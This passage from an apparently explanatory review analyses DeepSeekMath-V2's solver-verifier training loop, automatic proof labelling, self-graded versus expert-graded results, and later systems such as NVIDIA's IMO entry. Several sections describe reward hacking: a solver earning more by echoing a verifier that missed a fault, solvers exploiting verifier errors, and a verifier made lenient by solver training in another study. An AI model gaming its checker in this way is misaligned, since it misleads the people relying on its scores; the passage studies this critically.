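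However, the reward measures honesty by agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fault and scores the proof 1, a solver that also gives its own proof a 1 earns the full reward, while one that correctly gives it a 0 earns 0.76. The extra term therefore makes the problem slightly worse when both models miss the same fault.

### How skills pass from one round to the next

Unlike the networks in *RL Tango* and *V1*, each of DeepSeek's models starts with the skills of the one before it. Each round begins by training the verifier. A copy of the verifier then becomes the solver and trains on proofs. Finally, rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on the better outputs from a larger sample, combines both skills in one checkpoint. The next round's verifier starts from that checkpoint.

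The verifier stays fixed during solver training, so the solver's updates cannot make it more lenient, as they did in *Soft-SVeRL*. The solver can still exploit errors that the verifier misses. The inherited weights should also let practice in judging proofs improve proof-writing, as practice in judging seems to have helped LLaVA-Critic-R1 on other tasks. The drawback is that the solver and verifier are closely related, and Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resemble their own.

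### Labels without experts

As the solver's errors become subtler, experts take longer to find them. DeepSeek first helped its experts by showing them several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. The team then noticed that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that the meta-verifier could do this job. The automatic labelling rule has three steps:

1. The verifier writes n analyses of a proof.
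2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model writes m meta-assessments. The analysis is valid if most of them confirm the fault.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a valid fault, the proof gets 1. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

The paper does not give the values of n, m and k. For a small example, suppose n = 5, m = 3 and k = 2, and the solver has written this proof that a number N has an even number of divisors if it is not a perfect square: "Pair each divisor d of N with N/d. Every divisor then belongs to a pair, so the number of divisors is even." The proof never shows that d and N/d are different, which is the only step that requires N not to be a square. If N were 36, 6 would pair with itself. An expert might give the proof a score of 0.5.

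| Analysis | Score | Reported fault | Meta-assessments that confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | None | |
| B | 0.5 | Does not show that d and N/d differ | 3 of 3 |
| C | 1 | None | |
| D | 0.5 | Does not show that d and N/d differ | 2 of 3 |
| E | 1 | None | |

The lowest score is 0.5, and two analyses with that score are valid, so the proof gets 0.5. A majority vote would have given it 1. Huang and colleagues also found majority voting almost useless for checking proofs, because most checks miss subtle faults. They instead used GPT-5-mini to check progressively smaller parts of a proof and rejected the proof at the first reported error. This raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 86%.

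Different analyses could change the outcome. Suppose E had scored the proof 0 because N/d might not be a whole number. The meta-assessments should reject that objection, since d divides N. The lowest score would then be 0, with no valid analysis to support it, so the rule, read literally, would set the proof aside even though B and D are right. The rule also sets the proof aside if only B finds the gap. If none of the five analyses finds the gap, the flawed proof gets a score of 1.

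How often that happens depends mostly on n. Suppose each analysis has an independent 20% chance of finding the fault and the meta-assessments make no mistakes. Five analyses then produce the correct label 26% of the time and an incorrect label of 1 33% of the time. The rule sets aside the remaining 41%, so more than half of the labels that such proofs receive would be wrong. With 64 analyses, almost all of the labels would be right.

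So the labels can contain information that a single verdict lacks, even without an expert, because many analyses together find faults that one would probably miss. Training then teaches the verifier to find those faults in fewer attempts. This resembles the sharpening that Huang, Block and colleagues described for solvers, and it has the same limit. If each analysis had a 1% chance of finding a fault, all 64 would miss it about half the time. If the verifier never finds a proof's fault, the proof is always labeled 1, and the next verifier learns to accept that fault.

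In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figures. They also do not say how many rounds there were or how many proofs experts had scored before the switch, so readers cannot tell how much expert scoring the system needed before it could label its own data.

### Who graded the results

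The main test scores come from human experts. For two other tests, the system's own final verifier graded the proofs:

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, part of another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a competition for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, basic set | 99.0% | DeepSeek's experts |
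| IMO-ProofBench, advanced set | 61.9% | DeepSeek's experts |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas | Own verifier |
| IMO shortlist 2024 | Scores rise as the solver revises its proofs | Own verifier |

The best human score at Putnam 2024 was 90. IMO-ProofBench is a set of 60 proof problems from Google DeepMind researchers. Their Deep Think system scored 89.0% on the basic half and 65.7% on the advanced half.

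The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is weak evidence because DeepSeek's verifier graded the test, and only DeepSeek's solver had been trained to satisfy earlier versions of that verifier. The expert scores do not have this problem, but the experts who graded DeepSeek's solver on IMO-ProofBench worked for DeepSeek, while the scores for rival systems came from the benchmark's developers.

The competition scores also depend on a very large search. For each problem, the final solver writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of its analyses (preferring those that report faults), and writes a revised proof for each pair. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks. If every revised proof also gets 64 checks, a full 16-round search produces about 8,000 proofs and half a million checks for one problem.

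*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek's search method with a much smaller NVIDIA model, and its results suggest how much such a search can add. The model's score on the advanced set rose from 40.7% after the first search round to 53.4% after the fifth, with no further training.

The search is nevertheless good evidence that the solver learned to judge its own work. One network wrote and checked all the proofs, and on every problem it fully solved, its proof passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. A model that rated all its proofs correct would have ended the search at the first attempt.

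### How much the loop contributed

Shao and colleagues report no scores by training round, and they did not train a second solver against the first verifier for the same length of time. The strong starting model, the expert labels, the self-assessment reward and the search could each account for much of the result. *DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore shows that a system using the loop can write very good proofs, but not how much updating the verifier contributed.

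*MetaRubric* (2026), which revises the criteria for judging answers while the solver trains, made a comparison of this kind by freezing the final criteria and training a new solver on them from the start. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical questions, the new solver's score rose from 8.83 to 9.04, while the full method had reached 13.02. On a dental test it rose from 20.59 to 21.78, compared with 26.35 for the full method. The final criteria alone recovered only 5% and 21% of the gains, which suggests that criteria help most when they address the mistakes a solver is currently making. CURE's frozen test-writer, by contrast, trained a new solver about as well as the dataset's own tests did, and proofs could resemble either case.

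Regrading by others only partly supports DeepSeek's scores. Yang and colleagues had a language model, also from DeepSeek, grade DeepSeek's published proofs for the advanced set 64 times each. The average was 73.8%, well above the experts' 61.9%. The team then adopted a stricter rule, under which a proof gets 0 if any of its 64 grades is 0, and the score fell to 57.7%. They preferred this rule because its result was closer to the experts' score, so the agreement is not independent evidence for that score.

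Other systems have reached similar results without describing a loop of their own. The model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses 3 billion parameters at a time and learned to write and check proofs largely by imitating 816,000 examples from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It scored 72.9% on the whole benchmark, while the same grader gave DeepSeek's proofs 78.6%. Because DeepSeek also made the model it imitated, it may have learned some of what the loop produced.

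*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses off-the-shelf models, mainly Google's Gemini, without specialised training. Human experts rated the pipeline's proofs for the advanced set above DeepSeekMath-V2's. Only Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that scored 91.9%, did better. This weakens the case that strong proof-writing requires a specialised loop, but Google may have used similar methods to train Gemini.

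### What later systems kept

In 2026, a team at NVIDIA entered a system based on DeepSeek's design in the IMO itself. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe training two versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. One learned to imitate about 415,000 proofs, revisions, verdicts and meta-verdicts written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other learned to write proofs by reinforcement learning with a reward similar to DeepSeek's, but the team removed the self-assessment term by changing the weights from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0. The paper doesn't compare the two rewards, so the value of that term remains unclear. It also describes no updates to the verifier during this training, so the system apparently kept DeepSeek's reward for proofs and its search but did not co-evolve the two models.

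Reinforcement learning still helped. On 30 difficult problems, the original model scored 162 out of 210 points and the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 180. Each version wrote and checked its own proofs, and a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the scores.

The team also tested the three versions as verifiers on 300 proofs from the development problems. Each version judged each proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight verdicts were favourable:

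| Verifier | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained to write proofs by reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Trained by imitation of proofs and verdicts | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions, all 16 verdicts favourable | 1.1% | 81.3% |

Training the verifier to write proofs seems to have made it stricter, but not clearly better at telling good proofs from bad. The team chose the 300 proofs partly by the trained versions' own scores, which may distort the comparison with the original model. Strictness makes sense for deciding when to stop a search. Accepting a flawed proof ends the search, but a correct proof that is rejected stays in the pool, so the mistake only causes a delay.

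The jury, not human experts, decided which of the 300 proofs were flawed, so the 1.1% leaves out any mistake that the jury shared with the verifiers. Some shared mistakes showed up in the competition, where official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required, while its own verifier and the jury both estimated about 32. The whole difference came from two problems that both had graded too generously. More verdicts do not solve this problem. One proof that the system accepted during development got full marks in all 24 verdicts from the three versions, although a simple counterexample refutes its result.

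Labels from outside the loop could expose such mistakes. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label each step of 10,634 proofs in ordinary language, then trains verifiers that no longer need Lean. These verifiers did better on four of five benchmarks than verifiers trained with the same recipe on PRM800K's human labels. The team did not train verifiers on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so part of the gain may come from the proofs rather than Lean. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine agreement among several language models with human audits. Either method could supply some of the labels in a loop like DeepSeek's, particularly for proofs that pass every automatic check.

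### Proof-writing models in 2026

Competition scores have risen quickly since DeepSeekMath-V2. The leading systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 of 42 points at IMO 2025 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). A year later, the Chinese companies RedNote and Huawei each announced a perfect 42. The olympiad's organisers graded both sets of proofs, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026). An investor also reported perfect scores for four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, but AI agents graded those. These four scores are less certain because model graders overrated two of NVIDIA's proofs from the same competition.

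The perfect scores so far provide little evidence about co-evolution. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that Huawei and RedNote had not published enough technical detail for outsiders to compare their models' size, computation or number of attempts.
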